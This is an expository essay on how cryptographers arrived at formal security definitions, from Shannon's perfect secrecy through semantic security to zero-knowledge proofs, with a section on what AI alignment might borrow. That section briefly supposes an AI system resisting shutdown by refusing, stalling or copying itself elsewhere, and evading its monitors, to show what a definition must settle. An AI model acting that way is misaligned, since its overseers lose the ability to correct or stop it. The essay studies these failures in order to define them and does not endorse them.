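# How cryptography and privacy research settled on formal definitions, and what AI alignment can borrow

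## Before 1982: ciphers without a definition of security

A security definition is a precise statement of what a cryptographic scheme is, what an adversary may do to it, and what counts as the adversary winning. Cryptographers, who design ways to keep messages secret and genuine, have worked from such definitions since about 1982. Privacy researchers have had one since 2006, called differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output of an analysis. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, have proposed definitions but have not settled on any. All three histories raise the question of how researchers come to agree that a formula captures what they wanted.

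Mathematicians can prove that a cipher satisfies a definition of security, but they cannot prove that the definition matches what people meant by "secret" before the definition existed. People have to reach agreement on that through argument, examples, comparison with rival definitions, and use.

### Confidence from failed attacks

For most of the history of cryptography, the only reason to trust a cipher was that clever people had tried and failed to break it. This test has a poor record. The Vigenère cipher, which dates from the sixteenth century, shifts each letter of a message by an amount set by the matching letter of a repeating key word. This flattens the letter frequencies that codebreakers use against simpler ciphers, and for some three hundred years people called it the unbreakable cipher. Charles Babbage broke it in 1854 without publishing, and Friedrich Kasiski published a break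 in 1863. As Barak recounts in the textbook chapter *Cryptography*, Confederate generals still used it in the American Civil War, and Union officers read their messages. Even after the Second World War, some German generals refused to believe that the Allies had broken the Enigma machine.

Mathematical arguments were no more reliable. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, describe how writers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, including the algebraist Cardano, vouched for ciphers by counting the possible keys. But a cipher with many keys can still be weak. Simple substitution, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has 26! keys, about 4 × 10²⁶. Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), calculated that a machine testing a million keys a second would need trillions of years to find the right one. Yet a skilled analyst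 can break almost any such message of 25 letters or more without searching through the keys. Some letters are much more common than others in English, and in a message of 200 letters, a frequency count alone cuts the number of possible keys by a factor of about 10¹². Counting keys measures a cipher's strength against only the crudest attack, which is to try every key.

After enough of these failures, cryptographers gave up on proofs and went back to testing ciphers by attacking them. As late as 1979, Diffie and Hellman's *Privacy and Authentication* described a subject with "more facts and rules of thumb than theorems". Shannon had already seen why attack was a weak test. A cipher that resists every known method may still fail against a new one, and he observed that ciphers built to resist the known methods often led to new ones. He wanted assurance against any method, so he needed to state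 what the enemy must fail to do.

### Perfect secrecy

Call the message M and the ciphertext, the scrambled version that the enemy intercepts, E. Before the interception the enemy thinks each possible message has some probability P(M). Afterwards the probability is P(M | E), the probability of M given E. A cipher has perfect secrecy if

P(M | E) = P(M) for every message M and every ciphertext E,

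whatever probabilities the enemy began with. The enemy may have unlimited time and labour, and still the ciphertext changes none of his beliefs.

Shannon defended the formula by arguing that nothing weaker would be enough. If the equality fails anywhere, then in some situations the interception changes what the enemy believes, and so may change what he does. Shannon wrote that the definition follows from "our intuitive ideas of what perfect secrecy should mean". He also answered a purist's objection that the enemy at least learns that somebody sent a message, by noting that the sender can encipher a blank whenever there is nothing to send.

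Bayes' theorem gives an equivalent condition that is easier to check. Since P(M | E) = P(M) × P(E | M) / P(E), perfect secrecy holds exactly when P(E | M) = P(E), meaning every message is equally likely to produce a given ciphertext.

Shannon's smallest example has two messages, "yes" and "no", and two keys. Key A turns yes into 0 and no into 1, and key B does the reverse. Suppose the sender picks a key by tossing a fair coin, and an enemy who is already 90 per cent sure that the answer is yes intercepts a 0. A yes produces a 0 with probability 1/2 (under key A), and so does a no (under key B), so the overall probability of a 0 is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 1/2. The enemy's new probability for yes is (0.9 × 1/2) ÷ 1/2 = 0.9, unchanged by the interception. If the sender chose key A three times out of four, it would rise to 0.675 ÷ 0.7, or about 96 per cent.

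In the one-time pad, sender and receiver share a random key k as long as the message x. The ciphertext is x ⊕ k, where ⊕ means adding bit by bit and dropping the carry. With message 0110 and key 1011, the ciphertext is 1101, and adding the key again gives back 0110. For any n-bit message x and ciphertext y, exactly one key turns x into y, namely x ⊕ y, and the sender picks that key with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Each ciphertext therefore has probability 2⁻ⁿ whatever the message is, as perfect secrecy requires. Cryptographers had used the pad since the 1920s, and Shannon's theory explained why it worked.

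Perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. Suppose the key has n bits and the message has L bits, with L greater than n. An eavesdropper with unlimited time can decrypt the ciphertext under every key, which gives at most 2ⁿ results. There are 2ᴸ possible messages, so the eavesdropper can rule out those that never appear. Their probability has dropped to zero, so secrecy is no longer perfect. With a two-bit message and a one-bit key, for example, the eavesdropper can rule out at least two of the four possible messages. The argument applies to any cipher in which each key decrypts a ciphertext to a single message, however ingenious its design.

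Two people who want to exchange a terabyte in perfect secrecy must first exchange a terabyte of random key by some other secret route. Shannon thought this tolerable for correspondence between the highest levels of command, or where the possible messages were very few. Diffie and Hellman called the one-time pad "prohibitively expensive in most applications". Even the Soviet Union, which used one-time pads, found it too much trouble to manufacture so much key and began to use the same key for more than one message. American codebreakers noticed in October 1943, and their project, Venona, went on to expose hundreds of agents. Reuse destroys the secrecy because adding two ciphertexts with the same key cancels the key: (x ⊕ k) ⊕ (x′ ⊕ k) = x ⊕ x′. This leaves a mixture of two ordinary messages, which analysts can separate.

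Shannon's theorem covered a key that the sender uses once. For every definition since, cryptographers have had to ask about composition, which is what happens to a guarantee when people repeatedly use a system that satisfies it or use several such systems together.

The obvious way out was to assume a weaker adversary. Real eavesdroppers do not have unlimited time, and Diffie and Hellman distinguished unconditional security from computational security, which holds only because breaking the cipher would take too much computing. They also sorted attacks by what the attacker has: ciphertext alone, some matching pairs of message and ciphertext, or ciphertexts for messages the attacker chose. They did not define a successful attack as carefully. In *Privacy and Authentication*, a system protects privacy if nobody can deduce the message from the ciphertext without the key. Barak points out that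 a cipher might meet that kind of condition even if it reveals the first ten bits of every message. Requiring only that the attacker not learn the key is worse. In the lecture slides *Definitions!*, Albrecht gives the counterexample of a "cipher" that sends the message unaltered, which reveals nothing about the key because it never uses it.

### The parts of a modern definition

Goldwasser and Micali gave encryption a formal definition of security in 1982. Their method is easier to see on a simpler object, the pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that should look random. In *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, Rogaway (2004) uses the generator to show how Blum, Micali and Yao turned a vague wish into a definition.

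The definition begins with syntax, which specifies what counts as a generator, because nobody can measure how good a generator is before settling that. A generator is any function G that takes a seed of n bits and returns N bits, with N larger than n. A function that takes a 100-bit seed and always returns 200 zeros is therefore a generator, though a terrible one.

The adversary is an algorithm D with a button. In Game 1, each press returns the generator's output G(s) for a fresh random seed s, and in Game 0, each press returns N truly random bits. D's goal is to determine which game it is in, without being told. It outputs 1 to guess Game 1 and 0 to guess Game 0.

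The last part is a measure of success, the advantage:

Adv(D) = Pr[D answers 1 in Game 1] − Pr[D answers 1 in Game 0].

Blind guessing gives an advantage of zero. Against the all-zeros generator, D can press the button once and answer 1 if it sees two hundred zeros. This always happens in Game 1 and happens with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰ in Game 0, so the advantage is 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is almost 1.

Even a good generator, however, cannot keep the advantage small against every D. An adversary with unlimited time can list the generator's outputs for all 2ⁿ seeds and check whether the string it received is on the list. A truly random string is on the list with probability at most 2ⁿ/2ᴺ, which is no more than 1/2, so this D always has an advantage of at least 1/2. This is the same counting argument used against short keys. The definition therefore covers only efficient adversaries, whose running time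 grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and requires their advantage to be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as n grows. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰⁰ is not. This threshold prevents an efficient adversary from winning through repeated attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then m attempts succeed with probability at most m × p, which is still negligible when p is negligible and m is polynomial in n.

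Engineers often prefer claims with specific numbers, such as that no adversary running for 2⁶⁴ steps gets an advantage above 2⁻⁶⁴. Rogaway, who helped popularise this concrete style, thinks the language of polynomials and limits widened the gap between theorists and practitioners.

Cryptographers call two situations indistinguishable when no efficient adversary can tell them apart with more than negligible advantage. The existence of a generator whose output is indistinguishable from random bits is a hardness assumption, an unproved but well-studied claim that some problem has no efficient solution. Such assumptions lack the certainty of Shannon's theorem, but they allow short keys.

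Replacing the one-time pad's long random key with G(k) gives a cipher whose ciphertext is x ⊕ G(k). Suppose an efficient eavesdropper Q can tell encryptions of x from encryptions of x′ with advantage δ. Q would have no advantage with a truly random pad, so replacing that pad with G(k) must change Q's behaviour on at least one of the two messages, say x, by at least δ/2. This gives an attack on the generator. The attacker presses the button, XORs x with the string that comes back, passes the result to Q, and copies Q's answer (or reverses it, if Q's bias runs the other way). Q receives a ciphertext from the new cipher in Game 1 and one from a real one-time pad in Game 0, so the attack has an advantage of at least δ/2. If δ is more than negligible, the generator is not secure.

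A reduction is a proof that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve a problem that cryptographers assume to be hard. Shannon sketched the idea in 1949, suggesting that a cipher be built so that breaking it would require solving a problem "known to be laborious". But he did not define what counts as breaking a cipher that is less than perfectly secret, and a reduction needs such a definition. Under one, a 128-bit key can protect an enormous message, even though an eavesdropper could defeat the cipher by trying all 2¹²⁸ keys. Albrecht estimates that every ARM processor shipped by 2020, running for a hundred years, would complete about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far too few to try every key.

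### Alignment properties and the signs of convergence

An alignment property is something people want of an AI system's conduct, such as accepting shutdown, not deceiving its users, or not evading the people monitoring it. These short descriptions leave out parts that a definition needs. For accepting shutdown, a definition has to specify whether the object is a trained model alone or the model together with its tools and instructions, and whether the adversary is a user who tries to talk the system into resisting or the system itself. It also has to settle which behaviors count as failure, since the system could refuse the order, stall, or comply after copying itself elsewhere. A measure of success then needs a range of situations over which to take the probability. Different choices define different properties, and a system could satisfy one while failing another.

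A field has converged on a definition when later work builds on it and practitioners treat it as what they meant. One sign of convergence is that rival definitions fade or someone proves them equivalent. Rogaway (2019) gives an example in *An Obsession with Definitions*. Cryptographers had used garbled circuits, a technique for computing on hidden inputs, for some 25 years without defining it. He and his co-authors wrote two definitions of privacy for the technique. The first requires that an adversary cannot tell two garbled computations apart, and the second requires that an algorithm that never saw the hidden input could have produced the same data. The second implies the first, and the converse holds under a modest extra condition. When nearly the same schemes satisfy definitions that started from different intuitions, that is some evidence that the intuitions were about the same thing.

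Another sign of acceptance is that other results build on the definition, which Rogaway considers the main test of its worth. The last is that standards bodies, companies or governments require it. Acceptance comes in degrees and can differ among theorists, engineers and institutions. Theorists still use perfect secrecy as a reference point, although it has always been impractical for most users to require it.

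Wide adoption of a definition can also give people false confidence in it. In 2012 Fleischmann, Forler and Lucks proposed a definition for schemes that encrypt a message as it streams in. They intended it to cover the common mistake of reusing a number that should be fresh for each message. By 2014 designers had claimed that a dozen entries in CAESAR, a competition for encryption schemes, satisfied it. Rogaway and his colleagues then showed that a scheme could meet the definition and still, when a user reused the number, give less privacy than people expected.

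## 1982 to 1988: semantic security and its equivalents

Diffie and Hellman proposed public-key encryption in 1976. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages, and keeps another key secret to decrypt them. The first such systems used a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert without secret information. In RSA, named after Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, the sender encrypts a message m as mˢ mod n, the remainder when mˢ is divided by n. The numbers s and n are public, but only the recipient knows the two large primes whose product is n.

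This kind of encryption is deterministic, so a given message always produces the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper who suspects what the message is can encrypt the guess with the public key and compare the result with the ciphertext. *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (Sloan, 1986) gives the example of a message that must be a number from 0 to 10. The eavesdropper can find it with at most eleven trial encryptions, however hard the function is to invert.

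### Marked cards

Another weakness came to light through Robert Floyd's question of whether two people who do not trust each other could play poker over the telephone. In *Mental Poker*, Shamir, Rivest and Adleman (1979) proved that no fair deal is possible between players with unlimited computing power, then gave a protocol for players with limited computing power. Alice encrypts all 52 cards with her secret key and sends them to Bob in random order. Bob returns five, which become her hand. He picks five more for himself, adds his own encryption and sends them to Alice, who removes her encryption and sends them back for him to decrypt. The order of encryption does not matter, because each player encrypts by raising a card's number to a secret power modulo a large prime, and (xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ.

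Richard Lipton noticed that this protocol leaks information about the cards. Some numbers, called quadratic residues, are squares modulo a prime. Modulo 11, the nonzero squares are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. The secret powers in the protocol have to be odd, and raising a number to an odd power keeps squares square and non-squares non-square. With a secret power of 3, for example, card 3 becomes 5 and card 2 becomes 8. Bob can easily test whether an encrypted card is a square, so he learns about one bit per card, as Fortune and Merritt (1985) recount in *Poker Protocols*. The players could number the cards so that all of them are squares, but Lipton warned that other bits might still leak. In *Cheating at Mental Poker*, Coppersmith described two more ways to cheat.

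Lipton's trick extracts information about a message without inverting the encryption, so a definition that only prevents the adversary from recovering the message would not rule it out. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) compared trapdoor functions to a handkerchief over the face. The handkerchief may hide a stranger's identity, but an onlooker will still recognise his own mother behind it, and can see even a stranger's height and hair colour.

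A function may be hard to invert on random numbers but easy to invert on messages of a special form, such as English sentences. Michael Rabin had proposed encrypting a message m as m² mod n and had proved that inverting this function is as hard as factoring n. In his proof, an attacker squares a random number i modulo n and gives the result to an algorithm assumed to find square roots. Each square has four roots, so half the time the algorithm returns a root other than i or −i, which the attacker can combine with i to factor n. But suppose the algorithm works only on genuine messages, which are a tiny fraction of all numbers. It would then almost always fail on the square of a random number, and on the square of a message it would return only the message the attacker started with. Someone could therefore read every encrypted message without being able to factor n, and this would not contradict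 Rabin's theorem.

A function can be hard to invert and still reveal partial information about its input. Recovering x from gˣ mod p was thought to be hard for suitable g and p, but the last bit of x is easy to find, because x is even exactly when gˣ is a square mod p. Any deterministic public-key scheme also leaks partial information about the message. An eavesdropper can at least see whether the ciphertext is even, which is a property of the message because the same message always encrypts to the same ciphertext under a given key.

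### Two definitions

In 1982 Goldwasser and Micali required that the ciphertext give an adversary no advantage in guessing any easily computed yes-or-no property of the message. They proved that their own scheme met this requirement when all messages are equally likely. The journal version, *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), removed both restrictions and gave two definitions.

The one they called semantic security concerns what an adversary can work out about a message. Let f be any function of the message, such as its first bit, or the whole message. The adversary knows how likely each message is. Without the ciphertext, its best strategy is to name the likeliest value of f, which is right with probability

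p = the largest value of Pr[f(m) = v] over all v.

A scheme is semantically secure if, for every distribution of messages, every f and every efficient adversary A,

Pr[A(pk, c) = f(m)] ≤ p + a negligible amount,

where pk is the public key and c is an encryption of m. If the message is "yes" nine times out of ten, a blind guess is right 90 per cent of the time, and an adversary who sees the ciphertext can do only negligibly better. Goldwasser and Micali presented this as Shannon's perfect secrecy, restricted to adversaries with limited computing power.

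They called the other definition polynomial security, and most cryptographers now call it indistinguishability. One efficient algorithm looks at the public key and chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. A fair coin decides which of them to encrypt. A second efficient algorithm, T, receives the ciphertext c and guesses which message it contains. The scheme is secure if, for every such pair of algorithms,

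Pr[T(pk, m₀, m₁, c) is right] ≤ 1/2 + a negligible amount.

No deterministic public-key scheme satisfies this, since T can itself encrypt m₀ and compare the result with the ciphertext it was given. The sender has to use randomness, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts.

### Encrypting one bit

In Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, the recipient chooses two primes and publishes their product n, along with a number y that is not a square modulo either prime. For example, if the primes are 7 and 11, then n = 77 and y can be 6. To send a bit, the sender picks a random number r that shares no factor with n, and sends r² mod n for a 0 or y × r² mod n for a 1. With r = 2, a 0 becomes 4 and a 1 becomes 24; with r = 3, they become 9 and 54. Even with this tiny key, each bit has 15 possible ciphertexts.

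The recipient decrypts by checking whether the ciphertext is a square modulo each prime. The nonzero squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4. The ciphertext 4 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7 or by 11, and 4 is a square modulo both primes, so the bit is 0. The ciphertext 24 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 2 when divided by 11. Neither remainder is a square modulo its prime, so the bit is 1. With large primes the recipient cannot list the squares, but can raise the ciphertext to the power (p − 1)/2 modulo the prime p. The result is 1 for a square and −1 for a non-square. Modulo 7, 4³ = 64 leaves 1, while 3³ = 27 leaves 6, which is the same as −1.

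An eavesdropper who does not know the factors cannot run this check. The eavesdropper can quickly compute the product of the two results, called the Jacobi symbol, without factoring n, but that product is always 1, because it is 1 × 1 for an encrypted 0 and (−1) × (−1) for an encrypted 1. The quadratic residuosity assumption is that, when the factors of n are secret, no efficient algorithm can tell squares from non-squares among the numbers whose Jacobi symbol is 1. Gauss had discussed the problem in 1801, and Goldwasser and Micali knew of no efficient solution.

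Goldwasser and Micali proved that if this problem is hard for some numbers, nobody can do noticeably better than a coin toss on random ones. Encryption needs this guarantee because a problem that is hard for a few inputs but easy for most would be useless. Suppose an algorithm identifies squares correctly for 51 per cent of these numbers, and an attacker wants to know whether a particular number q is a square. The attacker multiplies q by many random squares. The products are random squares if q is a square and random non-squares if it is not. The attacker then compares how often the algorithm answers "square" on the products and on numbers known to be squares. With enough trials, the comparison almost certainly shows whether q is a square, so the problem would not be hard for any number. Goldwasser and Micali also showed that publishing y, a known non-square, does not make the problem easier.

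The scheme is wasteful because it turns every bit of the message into a number about as long as n. It needs a yes-or-no question that is easy to answer with the secret, but that no one can answer better than by tossing a coin without it. Yao (1982) showed that such questions exist whenever one-to-one trapdoor functions do, so the definition does not depend on the particular problem this scheme uses.

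### From one bit to a whole message

The sender encrypts a long message one bit at a time. Even if each bit is well hidden, many tiny leaks might add up to a large one. Goldwasser and Micali ruled this out with an early form of what cryptographers now call the hybrid argument.

Suppose that T can tell encryptions of 000 from encryptions of 111 because it outputs 1 for 40 per cent of encryptions of 000 and 70 per cent of encryptions of 111. An attacker changes 000 into 111 one bit at a time, and at each stage runs T on fresh encryptions to see how often it outputs 1. The rate rises by 30 points over three steps, so at least one step must raise it by 10 points or more. If the rate is 43 per cent for 100 and 67 per cent for 110, the step between them raises it by 24 points.

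Those two messages differ only in the middle bit, so the attacker can use T to test whether an unknown number z is a square. The attacker encrypts 1 as the first bit and 0 as the last, and puts z in the middle. T then receives an encryption of 100 if z is a square and of 110 otherwise. The attacker guesses "non-square" whenever T outputs 1. If z is equally likely to be a square or a non-square, the guess is right with probability 1/2 × 0.67 + 1/2 × 0.57 = 0.62, which contradicts the quadratic residuosity assumption.

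If the message has ℓ bits and the total gap is δ, some step has a gap of at least δ/ℓ. Since ℓ grows only polynomially with the key length, δ/ℓ is more than negligible whenever δ is. But for a message of a million bits, the argument guarantees the attacker only a millionth of the original gap.

Goldwasser and Micali then used this proof to build a poker protocol. Under their assumptions, neither player can discover a single bit about a hidden card, but the protocol works only for two players.

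### From indistinguishability to semantic security

The scheme therefore satisfies indistinguishability. But people who want secrecy care about what an eavesdropper can learn, which semantic security describes more directly. Goldwasser and Micali proved that indistinguishability implies semantic security. *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited* (Dodis and Ruhl, 1999) gives a shorter proof for functions whose values are easy to check when the message is known.

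Suppose a scheme is not semantically secure, so that some adversary A computes f(m) from the ciphertext with probability at least p + δ, where p is again the success rate of the best blind guess. Draw two messages m₀ and m₁ independently from the same distribution, and encrypt one of them. The distinguisher T runs A on the ciphertext and gets an answer b. If b equals f(m₀) but not f(m₁), T guesses m₀. If b equals f(m₁) but not f(m₀), T guesses m₁. Otherwise T guesses at random.

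Say the ciphertext contains m₀. By assumption, b = f(m₀) with probability at least p + δ. But A has seen nothing that depends on m₁, so b is only a blind guess at f(m₁) and matches it with probability at most p. Working through the cases gives

Pr[T is right] = 1/2 + 1/2 × (Pr[b = f(m₀)] − Pr[b = f(m₁)]) ≥ 1/2 + δ/2.

If blind guessing is right half the time and A is right 60 per cent of the time, T is right at least 55 per cent of the time. That is an average over random pairs of messages, so T must do at least this well on some pair, and the scheme fails indistinguishability.

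The original definition allows any f, including functions that no algorithm can compute, and for those T cannot make the comparison. Goldwasser and Micali's longer proof works without computing f. If A beats blind guessing, its output must depend on what was encrypted, so there is a pair of messages for which A outputs some value v noticeably more often when one is encrypted than when the other is. An attacker can find such a pair and v by sampling, and T then only has to check whether A outputs v.

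Dodis and Ruhl defended their restriction by questioning whether a guess helps an adversary who cannot check it. Goldwasser and Micali had already written in 1982 that it is dangerous for an adversary to understand a message even if he cannot prove what it says. They seem to be right, since a general who correctly guesses the date of an attack benefits whether or not he can verify the guess. The restriction does little harm in practice, though, because most of the facts people want to hide are easy to check against the message.

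### A third definition, and a proof that all three agree

In November 1982 Yao published a definition that started from information theory. Alice has a long series of messages and wants to send Bob as few bits as possible from which he can efficiently recover them all. Now give both of them the encryptions of those messages as well, but not the decryption key. A scheme is secure in Yao's sense if the ciphertexts do not help, so that the average number of bits per message stays the same up to a negligible amount:

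C(M) = C(M | E(M)) + a negligible amount,

where C(M) is the cost of sending messages from the source M, and C(M | E(M)) is the cost when Alice and Bob share the ciphertexts.

By then protocol designers were using polynomial security in their proofs, and Sloan, a student of Micali's, asked whether their protocols were secure in general or only by that definition. His thesis and *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems* (Micali, Rackoff and Sloan, 1987; journal version 1988) showed that all three definitions are equivalent.

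One direction of the equivalence, that semantic security implies indistinguishability, is simple to prove. Suppose T can tell encryptions of m₀ and m₁ apart, and a source sends each message half the time. A guess made without the ciphertext is right half the time. T can use the ciphertext to guess right more often, so the scheme is not semantically secure.

Charles Rackoff's proof that Yao's definition implies indistinguishability uses the same source. Each message amounts to one bit, so without ciphertexts Alice has to send one bit per message. Suppose the messages are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Alice sends only four bits, 1, 0, 1, 0, which show whether each neighbouring pair differs. Bob then knows that the series is either 10011 or its opposite, 01100. He runs T on the five ciphertexts and gets, say, 10110. This matches the first series in three places and the second in two, so he chooses the first.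 T may be only slightly better than a coin toss, but over a long enough series the majority is almost certain to be right. Because Bob has the ciphertexts, Alice can send one bit fewer, so the scheme fails Yao's definition.

For the converse, the proof replaces the genuine ciphertexts one at a time with encryptions of an unrelated message. Ciphertexts unrelated to the messages are no use to Alice and Bob, so if the shared ciphertexts help them, that help must drop at some step. At that step, their behaviour can be used to distinguish encryptions of two messages. This is the hybrid argument again, with whole ciphertexts in place of bits.

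### Changes to the wording

The definitions as first published were not equivalent, and Sloan had to adjust them. Goldwasser and Micali had let key generation depend on the message distribution. Sloan built a system that works normally except when all n-bit messages are equally likely, in which case it sends the all-zeros and all-ones messages unencrypted. The system fails indistinguishability because anyone can tell those two messages apart. But it still satisfies semantic security, because their combined probability is only 2 × 2⁻ⁿ and an adversary gains almost nothing on average. Sloan instead required the same keys to be secure for every distribution. The system fails this requirement, because a source may send only those two messages.

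He gave two reasons for the change. One was that it makes the definitions equivalent, which is circular if the equivalence is then used as evidence that the definitions are right. The other, which doesn't depend on the equivalence, was that cryptographers normally try to design systems that are safe for any messages, and Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme already was.

Yao's definition needed a different repair because a shared ciphertext is also a shared random string, which might help Alice and Bob compress their messages even if it revealed nothing about the contents. Sloan therefore let Alice and Bob use circuits, which can have a random string built in, so that the ciphertext's randomness would give them no extra advantage.

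He also separated two situations that earlier work had treated as one. If the recipient generates a fresh key after the sender has chosen the message, a definition can cover all messages. If the key is already public, the message may depend on it, and could even be the matching secret key. Proofs of security could fail for such a message, so the definition covers only messages that an efficient algorithm can find from the public key. The three definitions are equivalent within each situation, but not between the two.

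Later authors reworded semantic security again. In the version that Reyzin, in *Encryption*, takes from Oded Goldreich's 2004 textbook, the adversary may already have other information about the message, written h(m), and always knows its length, which encryption does not hide. In place of the best blind guess, the definition has a second algorithm. For every efficient A there must be an efficient B such that, for all message distributions and all functions f and h,

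Pr[A(pk, c, h(m), length of m) = f(m)] − Pr[B(h(m), length of m) = f(m)] is at most negligible.

B never sees the ciphertext. One way to build B is to have it generate its own key, encrypt a string of zeros as long as the message, and run A on the result. If the scheme satisfies indistinguishability, A does about as well with this fake ciphertext as with the real one.

### Why the equivalence was persuasive

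Micali and colleagues took the equivalence as evidence that they had found the right formalisation. The three definitions start from different ideas about what a ciphertext might reveal: facts about the message, a difference between two messages, or savings in communication. Reyzin similarly concludes that cryptographers' understanding of encryption is "quite robust", and adds that many people find the result surprising.

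The equivalence also let cryptographers use each definition where it works best. Semantic security is better for explaining what encryption is for, but it is awkward to prove because a proof has to cover every function, every distribution of messages and every baseline probability. Indistinguishability is easier to prove because it involves only two messages and a baseline of one half. Lipton and Regan point out in *Psst—It's The Definition* that the proof relating the two was difficult, but cryptographers needed it only once. Anyone with a new scheme can prove indistinguishability, and semantic security follows. Lipton and Regan attribute Goldwasser and Micali's 2012 Turing Award mainly to the definition rather than to any deep theorem.

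The three definitions are equivalent, but they all leave out the same kind of attack because they cover only an adversary who listens. Goldwasser and Micali noted in 1984 that a real attacker might also be a user of the system and exchange messages with the victim. Protection against attackers who can have chosen ciphertexts decrypted needed a stronger definition.

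## 1985 to 1990: zero knowledge and the simulator

At the end of a game of mental poker, the players want to check that nobody cheated. In Goldwasser and Micali's protocol, they could do this by revealing the secret factors behind their encryption, but anyone who has the factors can decrypt every card. In *Zero knowledge probabilistic proof systems*, a talk on the history of the subject, Goldwasser recalls asking whether players could prove they had followed the rules without revealing the factors.

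A proof usually reveals more than that a statement is true. For example, the ordinary way to prove that a number is the product of two primes is to name the primes. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989, first version 1985), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff asked how much of this extra knowledge a proof has to contain, and found that for some statements it need not contain any.

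### Proof by questioning

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince an efficient verifier that a statement is true. The two exchange messages, both may toss coins, and at the end the verifier accepts or rejects. (Later proposals for debate between AI systems adapt this arrangement.) An interactive proof has to meet two conditions:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both parties follow the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − a negligible amount.
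- Soundness: if the statement is false, the verifier accepts with at most negligible probability, whatever the prover does.

The verifier does not have to trust the prover at all, only its own coin tosses.

*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, gave an interactive proof that two graphs are not isomorphic, a kind of statement that had no known short written proof. A graph is a set of numbered points, some of them joined by edges, and two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one gives the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the renumbering, but has no such obvious evidence to show that they are not. In the interactive proof, the verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs by tossing a coin, renumbers its points at random and asks the prover which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic,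 the prover can always tell. If they are, the renumbered graph is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. When the test is repeated 20 times, the chance of guessing right every time is about one in a million.

An honest verifier learns nothing from the prover's answers except that the statement is true, because it already knows the results of its own coin flips. But a dishonest verifier could send a third graph and learn from the prover which of the two originals it matches, which the verifier might have been unable to work out alone. A definition of "revealing nothing" therefore has to cover verifiers that break the rules.

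### The definition

The verifier's view is everything it sees during the conversation, including its own coin tosses. A proof system with prover P is zero-knowledge if

for every efficient verifier V\* there is an efficient algorithm M such that, for every true statement x, the output of M(x) is indistinguishable from the view of V\* when it talks to P about x.

M is the simulator. It produces what the verifier would have seen, but without access to the prover.

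The definition fixes the prover and requires that a simulator exist for every verifier. This order of quantifiers matters because it lets the simulator depend on the verifier and run the verifier's program. Without that access, no single transcript generator could work for all verifiers, since different verifiers ask different questions. If the definition required a simulator only for the honest verifier, the proof that two graphs are not isomorphic would count as zero knowledge, even though it reveals information to a dishonest one.

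Goldwasser and colleagues also explain why the view includes the verifier's coin tosses. Suppose the verifier picks a random number x and sends x² mod n, and the prover replies with a random square root y. Anyone could fake these two messages by choosing y first and squaring it. But the verifier also knows x, and a second root of the same square often reveals the factors of n, as in Rabin's proof. For example, if n is 77 and x is 2, the prover might reply with 9, and 9 − 2 = 7 is a factor of 77. A simulator that had to produce x as well would have to factor n.

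### Proving that two graphs match

Suppose a prover knows a renumbering φ that turns graph G₀ into graph G₁ and wants to show that the graphs are isomorphic without revealing φ. Each round of the protocol that Goldreich and colleagues designed has four steps.

1. The prover picks a random renumbering π, applies it to G₁ and sends the resulting graph H.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks the prover to match H with either G₀ or G₁.
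3. If the verifier asked about G₁, the prover sends π. If it asked about G₀, the prover sends π∘φ, which means φ followed by π.
4. The verifier applies this renumbering to the graph it asked about, and rejects unless the result is H.

For example, let G₀ have edges 1–2 and 2–3, and let G₁ have edges 1–3 and 2–3. Then φ swaps 2 and 3, which turns G₀ into G₁. If π changes 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, then H has edges 1–2 and 1–3. The prover sends π if asked about G₁. If asked about G₀, it sends φ followed by π, which swaps 1 and 2 and leaves 3 alone. Anyone can match graphs this small, but Goldreich and colleagues knew of no fast method for large ones.

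If the graphs are not isomorphic, H can be isomorphic to at most one of them, so the prover fails each round with probability at least 1/2 and passes all m rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ. If they are isomorphic, the prover can always answer. Each answer on its own is just a random renumbering. The verifier could work out φ from both answers for the same H, but it gets only one.

This suggests that the protocol reveals nothing, but a dishonest verifier might choose its question by studying H instead of tossing a coin. Goldreich and colleagues warned that "we cannot really trust our intuition in such matters", and gave a proof.

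### The simulator and rewinding

The simulator has the two graphs and the verifier's program, V\*, but not φ. It first chooses V\*'s coin tosses and keeps them fixed. In each round it guesses which graph V\* will ask about, applies a random renumbering ψ to that graph, and gives V\* the result as H. If V\* asks about the graph it guessed, the simulator answers with ψ and records the round. If V\* asks about the other graph, the simulator cannot answer, so it deletes the attempt, returns V\* to its state before receiving H, and tries again with a new guess and a new H. Cryptographers call this rewinding.

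Because the graphs are isomorphic, random renumberings of G₀ and G₁ have the same distribution. H therefore reveals nothing to V\* about the guess, so the guess is right with probability exactly 1/2 whatever strategy V\* uses. Each round takes two attempts on average.

The simulator's record has the same probability distribution as a real conversation. In a real conversation, H is a random renumbering of G₁, V\* chooses the question after seeing H, and the answer is a random choice among the renumberings that turn the requested graph into H. The simulator discards half of its attempts, but it does so equally often for every possible H, so each H it keeps is still a random renumbering of G₁. V\* chooses the questions in the same way, and ψ is a random choice among the renumberings that turn the requested graph into H.

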